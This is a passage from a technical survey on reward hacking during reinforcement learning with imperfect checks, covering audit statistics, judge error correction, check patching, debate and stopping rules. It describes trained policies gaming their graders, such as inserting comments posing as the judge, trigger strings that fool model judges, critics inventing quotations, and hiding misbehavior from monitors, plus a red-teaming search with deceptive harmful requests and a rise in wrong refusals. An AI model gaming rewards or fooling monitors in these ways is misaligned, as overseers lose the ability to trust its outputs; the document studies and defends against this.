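where bad<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one. In the example, each suspicious pass had a 10% chance of an audit, so each bad one found there counts as 10. Each bad one found elsewhere counts as 122.5. Moya and colleagues use these weights to estimate how training should change the policy, and they show that the estimate is correct on average if every pass has a known probability above zero. Passes that nobody could have chosen, such as outputs too long for the auditing tool, fall outside the guarantee.

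For rare errors, the most efficient audit probability is roughly proportional to the square root of the chance that the output is bad, so an output that is 100 times as likely to be bad should be audited about 10 times as often. Very small audit probabilities are risky. If an output with a one in 10,000 chance of being audited is audited and found to be bad, it adds 10,000 bad outputs to the estimate. Setting a minimum audit probability for every passing output prevents this.

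### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

Experts are expensive, so a developer may use a language model as the auditor and have it flag passes that look bad. The auditor's *sensitivity* is the share of bad passes that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good passes that it leaves alone. If a is the share of all passes it flags, then

$$a = \underbrace{\text{sens} \cdot b}_{\text{correct flags}} + \underbrace{(1 - \text{spec})(1-b)}_{\text{false alarms}}$$

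Solving for b gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978:

$$b = \frac{a + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

Suppose the auditor flags 4% of passes, with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 80%. The corrected share of bad passes is (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. In every 1,000 passes, the auditor flags about 20 of the 26 bad ones and about 20 good ones, so about half of its flags are false alarms.

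The corrected estimate depends heavily on the specificity. A specificity of 97% instead of 98% would lower the estimate from 2.6% to 1.3%, and 99% would raise it to 3.8%. Lee and colleagues derive a standard error that includes the uncertainty in all three rates. If the auditor has examined 10,000 passes, and experts measured its accuracy on 100 bad and 400 good ones, the 2.6% estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so most of the expert labels should go to good passes. Under Lee and colleagues' approximate rule, experts would label between seven and eight good passes for each bad one here.

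If the auditor flags fewer passes than we would expect from false alarms alone, the formula gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets these estimates to zero. A zero doesn't show that there are no bad passes, and no correction can recover the true rate from a judge that never flags anything. In one case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-transaction agents, a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

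A perfect score on a small test of the auditor causes a similar problem. An auditor that catches all ten bad passes in a test could still have a sensitivity as low as 74%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allows for this with a Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half a success and half a failure to each count. The estimated sensitivity is then 95%, with a wide range around it.

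It may be better to skip the model and have the experts label passes directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of a fixed number of expert labels, assuming that the model can examine unlimited outputs and that the experts label a random sample. If the auditor makes both kinds of error at the same rate e, using it gives the smaller variance when

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2} \le b(1-b)$$

So when errors are rare, the auditor's error rate has to be lower than the share of passes that are bad. If 1% of passes are bad, the auditor must judge both good and bad ones correctly about 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

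### Why the auditor misses more than its test suggests

Developers usually measure an auditor's sensitivity on ordinary mistakes, which differ from the bad outputs that a trained policy gets past the check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as verifiers on answers from 15 models and found that they caught a much smaller share of wrong answers when those answers came from stronger models. Weak models often reveal their errors by contradicting themselves, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for single steps in difficult mathematics, where three verifiers spotted errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

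The difference can be large even between two models of moderate strength. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. Its Youden's index J, which is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen correction, was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. With J so close to zero, the verdicts on Gemma's answers carried almost no information.

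Training adds a selection effect, because the policy learns to produce more of the bad outputs that the check passes. If the auditor is a model similar to the check, it will often miss the same outputs. Suppose 10% of passes are bad, with 1% being ordinary errors and 9% being copies of an exploit. The auditor catches 80% of the ordinary errors but only 10% of the exploits. If its specificity is 98%, it flags 3.5% of all passes. A developer who assumes a sensitivity of 80% would then estimate that only 1.9% of passes are bad.

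Agreement between auditors doesn't rule this out. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two models from different companies judged whether software agents had taken forbidden shortcuts, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. Humans labeled 23 of the cases on which the models agreed, and the models' shared verdict was right in 18. The researchers picked mostly difficult cases, so this result doesn't measure overall accuracy, but it shows that both models can be wrong together. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The policy that learned to write made-up refusals also fooled both models used to evaluate it.

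Some tasks are easier to audit. *EvilGenie* (2025) used GPT-5 to detect cheating on programming-contest problems. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. The paper notes that other researchers had less success with larger bodies of code. In either case, the developer should measure the auditor's sensitivity, the share of bad passes it catches, on outputs from the current policy. This requires experts to label some passes that the auditor did not flag, because any bad passes it missed are among the unflagged ones.

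### Combining a model's flags with expert labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the auditor's flags without having to trust them. The auditor examines every pass, and experts label a random sample of the same passes. The version known as PPI++ estimates the bad share as

$$\hat{b} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{sample}})$$

where Ȳ is the share of the sample that experts found bad, a<sub>all</sub> and a<sub>sample</sub> are the shares that the auditor flagged among all passes and in the sample, and λ is a weight chosen to minimize the variance.

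Suppose experts find 2.6% of their sample bad. The auditor flags 4.5% of the sample but only 4.0% of all passes. The sample therefore probably has a slightly higher share of bad outputs than the full set of passes, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate falls to 2.35%. If the flags were unrelated to whether outputs are bad, the best λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the experts' figure. A poor auditor therefore makes the estimate less precise than a good one would, but does not bias it, provided the experts' labels are right.

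The next table compares four ways to use 1,000 expert labels in the earlier example, where 2.6% of passes are bad and the auditor has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Its figures apply when the auditor has examined a very large number of passes.

| Use of the 1,000 expert labels | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Count bad passes in a random sample, without the auditor | 0.50 |
| Measure the auditor's accuracy, then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.62 |
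| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.39 |
| Stratify: label 222 flagged and 778 unflagged passes | 0.28 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the auditor, as the rule from Lee and colleagues predicts for an auditor this inaccurate. Fiedler reports that an earlier comparison, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), also found PPI++ more efficient. Stratifying by the auditor's flags does best here because it puts more of the labels where the experts' verdict is hardest to predict.

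The methods also differ in what must stay constant if the developer reuses old labels. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the bad share in the labeled sample differs from the share in the outputs under study, while the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. But it needs the auditor's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and training tends to change them. The resulting bias is proportional to 1/J. When the true bad share is small, overestimating the specificity by two points adds about 2.5 points to the estimate if J is 0.8, and about 10 points if J is 0.2.

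Fiedler found that this bias can reverse a comparison. In one case, using the same calibration labels to correct two models' results made the difference in accuracy negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. Two checkpoints of the same policy can differ in the same way, so a correction based on an earlier checkpoint's labels might show the bad share falling while it is rising. With either method, collecting new labels for each checkpoint avoids the problem.

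### Repeating the audit during training

A single audit at the end of training can't show when a problem began, but repeated audits are more likely to produce a wrong limit. If a developer computes a 95% upper limit at each of 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 64%. Dividing the 5% allowance equally among the 20 audits keeps that chance at or below 5%. Each limit then needs 99.75% confidence, so if n outputs are audited and none are bad, the upper limit is about 6/n instead of the 3/n given by the rule of three. An upper limit of 0.11% at every checkpoint would require auditing about 5,400 outputs each time and finding no bad ones.

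A developer may also want to stop labeling as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this because they require a sample size fixed in advance. *Anytime-valid* intervals remain correct however often the developer looks at the results, so the developer can add labels for one checkpoint until the interval is narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops these intervals for model labels combined with human audits. Pooling labels from different checkpoints could hide a recent rise in the share of passing outputs that are bad, because each checkpoint is a different policy.

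Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest estimated bad share creates another bias. Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a true bad share of 0.85% and each estimate has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.5% on average. Sarkar and Baichoo make the same point about using a graph of accuracy to choose how many answers to sample, and they construct bands that cover the entire graph at once. For 100 questions and 64 possible sample sizes, a band of about ±3 percentage points required 192,000 answers with a standard design and 79,133 with their paired design. Auditing a fresh sample from the chosen checkpoint usually takes less work.

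Small changes are also hard to detect. The difference between two independent stratified audits like the one above has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, so only a change of about half a point or more would stand out from chance. A slow rise from 0.85% to 1.2% could easily go unnoticed. If one exploit suddenly came to account for most passing outputs, it would be obvious even in a sample of 50.

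### When the mix of prompts changes

The share of passing outputs that are bad can rise across all prompts combined even if it stays constant on each prompt. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, it rose from 0.65% to about 25%.

Li and colleagues give a formula for the full size of this shift. Write v<sub>x</sub> for the reference model's pass rate on prompt x and b<sub>x</sub> for the bad share of its passes. As the ideal policy's pass rate approaches 100% on every prompt, the pooled share changes by

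$$-\frac{\text{Cov}(v_x, b_x)}{\text{average of } v_x}$$

In the two-prompt example, the pass rates were 90% and 1%, and the bad shares were 0.1% and 50%. The covariance is −0.111 and the average pass rate is 0.455. Dividing the first by the second and reversing the sign gives a rise of 24.4 percentage points in the share of passing outputs that are bad. If pass rates and bad shares are uncorrelated across prompts, this share does not change. A developer can use a pilot audit to estimate the rise before training, then compare the estimate with the actual increase.

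To separate the two causes during training, the developer can also calculate the pooled share using each prompt's original weight. If the ordinary pooled share rises but the reweighted one doesn't, only the mix of prompts has changed. If both rise, bad outputs are becoming a larger share of passes within prompts. Few developers can audit enough passes for each prompt, but they can group prompts by their pass rate before training and audit each group. The groups must stay the same throughout training, because regrouping prompts by their current pass rate would combine the two effects again.

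The fixed weights can also reveal a rise in bad passes when the ordinary pooled share barely changes. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt each supply half of the passes, and 1% of the easy prompt's passes and 21% of the hard prompt's are bad. The pooled share is 11%. Suppose that after training on other prompts, the easy prompt supplies 90% of the passes and its bad share has risen to 10%, while the hard prompt's is still 21%. The pooled share is then 11.1%, but with the original equal weights it would be 15.5%.

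### What to report

Results on check errors are hard to compare because papers omit much of the information an estimate depends on. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on their survey of 58 studies. Its main items for a run with a pass/fail check are as follows.

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| The check | Identity, version and settings, the share of outputs it can handle, and any limit on output length |
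| Its errors | False-pass and false-rejection rates (or J) with intervals, measured on what the policy itself produces when training begins and again when it ends |
| Structure of the errors | Separate tests of false passes and false rejections, results of deliberate attacks on a judge model, and the rate of invalid responses |
| The training run | A more trustworthy reward beside the training reward, the best and final checkpoints, and variation between random seeds |
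| The evaluation | The grader used for final scores, results by problem and category, and more than one model family |
| Data | Audited answer keys, and the check's verdicts and code |

For the second row, the developer has to label a random sample of failures as well as passes, because both error rates also depend on the outputs that failed. In the example with 10,000 outputs, about 85% of the sampled failures would be bad, which implies about 990 bad outputs among the 1,170 failures. Adding the 10 bad passes gives about 1,000 bad outputs in total, so the false-pass rate is about 1%. The same sample also provides the false-rejection rate.

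For the audit, the report should give the number of passes, the number audited and the number found bad in each group, along with the rule that defined the groups. The stratified result above would read: "2,000 suspicious passes, 200 audited, 60 bad; 98,000 others, 800 audited, 2 bad; estimated bad share 0.85%, standard error 0.18 points." The report should also say who or what supplied the labels. If a model did, Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each policy it graded, with an interval, and the difference between policies. Sharing one calibration between policies requires that the interval for that difference include zero, but this isn't enough, because a small sample could hide a real difference.

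Releasing the audited outputs with their labels and selection probabilities lets other researchers recalculate the share of passing outputs that are bad under a different standard. For example, someone who cares about valid reasoning could relabel right answers as bad if they rest on flawed steps.

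## Correcting the check and the policy during training

When an audit finds outputs that passed but should have failed, a developer can patch the check, use a better check on some training steps, correct the policy's updates directly, or keep the policy closer to the reference model. The best choice depends on how many trustworthy verdicts the developer can obtain and how much the policy has already learned to exploit the error.

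### Patching the check

The most direct remedy is to make the check reject the bad outputs that the audit found. If there are too many errors to fix at once, the number of false passes each patch removes is a poor guide to which patch to apply first. Li and colleagues showed this with their 64 multiplication problems. On each problem, the check accepted two wrong answers, one that passed on all 64 problems and one that passed only on that problem. One patch made the check reject the shared answer on every problem, and another made it reject all the individual ones. Each patch removed 64 false passes, so they would rate equally in a static audit.

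Removing the shared answer worked better. At the learning rate a developer would have chosen without knowing the true answers, the model trained with this patch was right 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the model trained with the other patch. At three times that learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 22 to 55. The check's average reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer would not have been able to tell from it which patch was worse.

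Part of the gap arose because the starting model did not produce the two kinds of wrong answer equally often, not because errors spread between problems. A control policy with separate parameters for each problem still showed a gap of 6 points. That accounts for most of the 8-point gap at the lower learning rate but little of the 38-point gap at the higher one. The model was tiny and the errors were planted, but the result supports the earlier advice to start with errors that work on many prompts.

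A patch can also reject good outputs, like the model-written tests that rejected code known to be correct, so the developer should run the patched check on a sample of good outputs before using it in training. Pass rates from before and after a patch also aren't directly comparable. If 10% of outputs are copies of an exploit that the patch blocks, the pass rate drops by 10 points as soon as the patch is applied, even though the policy hasn't changed.

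Patching the check may come too late if the exploit already dominates the policy's outputs. The patched check no longer rewards the exploit, but the policy can recover only if it still produces some good outputs. If 2% of its outputs are good, a group of 16 samples has a 28% chance of containing at least one. If 0.1% are good, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly every group contains only failures, which give the policy nothing to learn from. In that case, returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit became dominant takes much less compute than continuing to train.

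### Using a trusted check on some steps

A developer who can't repair the check may have a better one that is too slow or expensive to use on every step. In their arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues tested occasional use of a better check by replacing the faulty one with exact comparison on some steps. For errors that had caused a plateau, one exact step in every 10 was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For errors that had caused collapse, one exact step in 10 only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it took exact comparison on every second step.

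A 500-step run produced 128,000 outputs, so the first schedule requires 12,800 trusted verdicts and the second requires 64,000. Human experts could not supply that many verdicts for either schedule, but a larger test suite could.

In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and combined it with correct work, which satisfied both checks. The false-pass rate on the faulty check's steps still rose to 100%. Every output then passed on those steps, so their advantages were all zero and the policy learned only from the exact steps. Under the one-in-10 schedule, nine tenths of the computation is wasted from that point on, so the developer might as well stop using the faulty check.

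A leftover trigger is harmless in itself if it is a word like "Certainly", but it might be a comment addressed to the judge. Either kind makes the faulty check useless for monitoring, because the check would pass the policy's outputs whether right or wrong.

### Correcting the updates with audit labels

Audit labels can also correct the policy's updates directly. In *projected audit correction*, which Moya and colleagues introduced, the developer estimates which change to the model's parameters would make false passes more common, then moves the parameters the other way without lowering the pass rate. Each round has five steps:

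1. **Sample.** The policy produces outputs, and the check passes or fails each one.
2. **Audit.** Each passing output has a known probability of an audit, and the bad ones found get the weights described in the previous section.
3. **Estimate two gradients.** The same outputs give estimates of g, the gradient of the probability of a pass, and h, the gradient of the probability of a false pass.
4. **Project.** Subtract from h the part that points along g:

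$$w = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

5. **Update.** Take the ordinary training step, then a second step in the direction −w. The second step is as long as the first, or has a set minimum length if the first is very short.

Every pass is either good or false, so the gradient of the probability of a good pass is g − h. A small step along −w leaves the pass rate unchanged because w is at right angles to g. Any fall in false passes therefore brings an equal rise in good passes.

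For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradient of its pass rate is g = (2, 0), and the gradient of its false-pass rate is h = (1, 1). Removing the component of h along g leaves w = (0, 1). Subtracting 0.01w from the parameters lowers the rate of false passes by 1 percentage point and raises the rate of good passes by 1 point. Subtracting 0.01h instead would lower the rate of false passes by 2 points, but failures would replace them, so the pass rate would also fall by 2 points and the rate of good passes would stay the same.

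The proof that this works assumes exact gradients, correct labels, a check that never rejects a good output, and audits that cover every bad pass the policy produces. It also assumes that w stays large enough to have an effect. If h points in exactly the same direction as g, w is zero and the correction does nothing. Under these assumptions, the bad share of passes b after training time t satisfies

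$$b(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,b(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness, and D is an upper limit on how fast ordinary training raises the log-odds of bad to good passes. The effect of the initial bad share fades, but ordinary training can sustain a bad share of up to D/(4λκ). If D is 1 and λκ is 5, this limit is 5%.

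Because of the weights, auditing a random fraction of passes gives the same estimate on average as auditing every pass. With few audits, however, the estimate is noisy, and an individual correction may not reduce false passes.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the check tested only the last pair. The hint in each prompt had the right last pair but at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint produced a false pass. Each run lasted 20 rounds of 16 outputs, and the figures are averages over five runs.

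| Training | Outputs that pass | Outputs that are correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | – |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| With correction, all passes audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

The projection made little difference to the final share of correct outputs. Without it, 98.4% of outputs were correct with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of passes audited. The projection did speed up learning. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of outputs were correct with it and 65.6% without it. The simpler version probably works because g − h is the gradient of the probability of a good pass. If the correction is the right size, this version is the same as training on the true reward, as estimated from the audits.

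The test favored the method because 56% of passes were bad from the start, so the first few audits were almost certain to find the exploit. If 0.11% of passes had been bad, as in the example with 10,000 outputs, 72 random audits would have had only an 8% chance of finding one, and the correction would usually have had no bad pass to use. Auditing suspicious passes more often than others would help, but while an error is still rare, searching for it and patching the check works better.

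### What a KL penalty preserves

A stronger KL penalty requires no labels, but it holds the policy to the reference model's mix of good and bad passes even when training would have improved that mix. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, when each accepted wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty cut the bad share of passes by about 10 percentage points and reached 97.8% accuracy. With β at 0.3, the bad share stayed at its initial level of about 13%, and accuracy was only 82.1%. A bad share of 13% limits accuracy to 87%, and accuracy was another 5 points lower because some outputs still failed the check.

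The penalty would help with a wrong answer that passes the check on every problem. In that case, GRPO without a penalty raised the bad share by more than 60 points, leaving the trained model with a far worse mix of answers than the reference model. A stronger penalty will limit the damage if audits show the bad share on each prompt rising above the reference model's, but the penalty will slow the improvement if that share is falling.

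At ordinary strengths, the penalty also guarantees very little. Moya and colleagues derive a limit on how far it lets the policy drift. Suppose training starts at the reference model, with pass rate v<sub>0</sub>, and each step improves the objective, which is the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence. The objective starts at v<sub>0</sub> and never falls below it, while the pass rate can't exceed 1, so

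$$\text{KL} \le \frac{1 - v_0}{\beta}$$

The limit is 7.6 nats when the starting pass rate is 69.5% and β = 0.04. That is enough, by the two-bin formula, to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million error to about 60%.

### Whether repeated repair converges

A repaired check still has errors, and training will continue to optimize the policy against them. Repeated repair converges only if each round leaves fewer errors that optimization can find. The published evidence so far covers only one or two rounds.

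Li, Wu and Liu's hardened judge prevented every collapse in their training runs. In the fresh search for trick strings mentioned earlier, they used a different random seed and found 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string fooled the hardened judge.

| Hardened judge | Strings held out from the first search | New strings from the second search |
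|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 0.50% | 8.75% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.42% | 10.25% |
| Omni-Judge, simple sampling of training strings | 32.25% | 31.00% |
| Omni-Judge, equal exposure to nine kinds of string | 10.00% | 12.25% |

The first two judges looked almost perfect until the second search. These are worst-case figures, because a question counts if any one of thousands of strings succeeds. A policy would still have to find that string. When the researchers instead searched using the hardened judges' own predictions, they found no string that worked on the two judges they tried. They did not harden the judges a second time, so nobody knows whether a third search would have found fewer.

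The choice of training examples can matter more than their number. When Li, Wu and Liu hardened Omni-Judge with 10 strings covering all nine kinds, strings held out from the first search fooled it on 4% of questions, compared with 30% for the original judge. When they used the 10 strings that had fooled judges on the most questions, the rate was 98%. A set of 50 strings from several kinds also did very badly, apparently because two kinds supplied 41 of them. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run, but together they show that hardening can make a judge worse and that developers should test a hardened judge on kinds of output left out of its training.

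*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repaired both a reward model and a policy. A separate model wrote deceptive requests for harmful content, each with a harmful and a safe answer. The researchers recorded which requests led the policy to answer harmfully, which led the reward model to give the harmful answer a high score, and which did both. They fine-tuned the reward model first, because it would otherwise have kept rewarding the same harmful answers, and then trained the policy against the repaired version.

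The search found failures in 63.5% of attempts before the repair and 4.3% afterwards. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 75% to 95%. That share reached 86% in a separate comparison that repaired only the policy and used somewhat less data. The search builds its requests from a fixed list of topics, personas, goals and tactics, so the 4.3% is weak evidence about attacks outside that list.

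The repair also made the policy refuse 10% of harmless requests in one test, up from 7%. Without the training data meant to prevent wrong refusals, it refused 19%. Liang and colleagues argue that removing the remaining failures would cause many more wrong refusals, since these failures often involve ambiguous requests, but they did not run a second repair to test this.

*Debate* is a way to strengthen the check as the policy improves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The smaller Flash Lite was the judge and stayed fixed throughout training. The policy wrote a solution as the generator and argued that the solution was wrong as the critic. The judge gave eight independent verdicts. If six favored the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and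 the critic received 0.25.

When the generator trained without a critic, its reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator's accuracy remained near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the true answers supplied the reward, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the first figure and the last.

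The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so gentler training may explain part of the stability. The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every prompt, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues believe that players in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with false criticisms.

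Any method that penalizes detected misbehavior may teach the policy to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) examine this risk in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

### When to stop

GRPO's results in the digit-replacement test show that a rising reward is no reason to continue training. Kenton and colleagues point out that without true labels, nobody can identify the best stopping point. A stopping rule therefore has to depend on audited quality, and the developer should write it down before training so that a rising reward can't influence it.

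The rule requires two audited figures: the share of all outputs that are good and the share of passing outputs that are bad. The second figure can fall while false passes become more common. For example, if the pass rate rises from 30% to 60% and the share of passing outputs that are bad falls from 20% to 15%, false passes rise from 6% to 9% of all outputs.

| Audit result | Action |
|---|---|
| Good outputs are increasing and the bad share of passes is within its limit | Continue |
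| Good outputs are increasing but the bad share is above its limit | Pause, identify the kinds of error and patch the check |
| Good outputs have leveled off while the reward keeps rising | Stop and audit the newest passes for an exploit |
| Good outputs have clearly decreased | Return to the last good checkpoint and repair the check before resuming |
| The audit is too small to tell | Label more outputs before continuing |

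A fall in the share of good outputs is clear only if it is larger than sampling error would likely produce. If about 75% of outputs are good and the developer labels 500 at each of two checkpoints, the fall would have to be more than about 5 percentage points.

Scores that take less work than an audit can show when to do the next audit early. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checks for robot policies, recommends scoring each batch with both the training check and a panel of checks that the policy has never been trained against. A policy that has only learned to satisfy the training check will score well on that check and badly on the panel. But the panel may share the check's blind spots, as the two evaluators fooled by made-up refusals did, so a small gap between the scores can't replace an audit. Like any test used for monitoring, the panel must not be used in the reward.

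Stopping training at the right moment preserves only what the policy has already learned. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, stopping the weak-judge run at its peak would have helped less than using the strong judge. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench, while the policy trained with the strong judge scored 0.316 at its last checkpoint.

After each repair, the developer should search for errors again on the current policy and record how much effort it takes to find the next false pass. If that effort grows from round to round, the repairs are making progress. If new kinds of false pass are still as easy to find, another patch is unlikely to be enough, and the developer should hold off on training until they have a different check.
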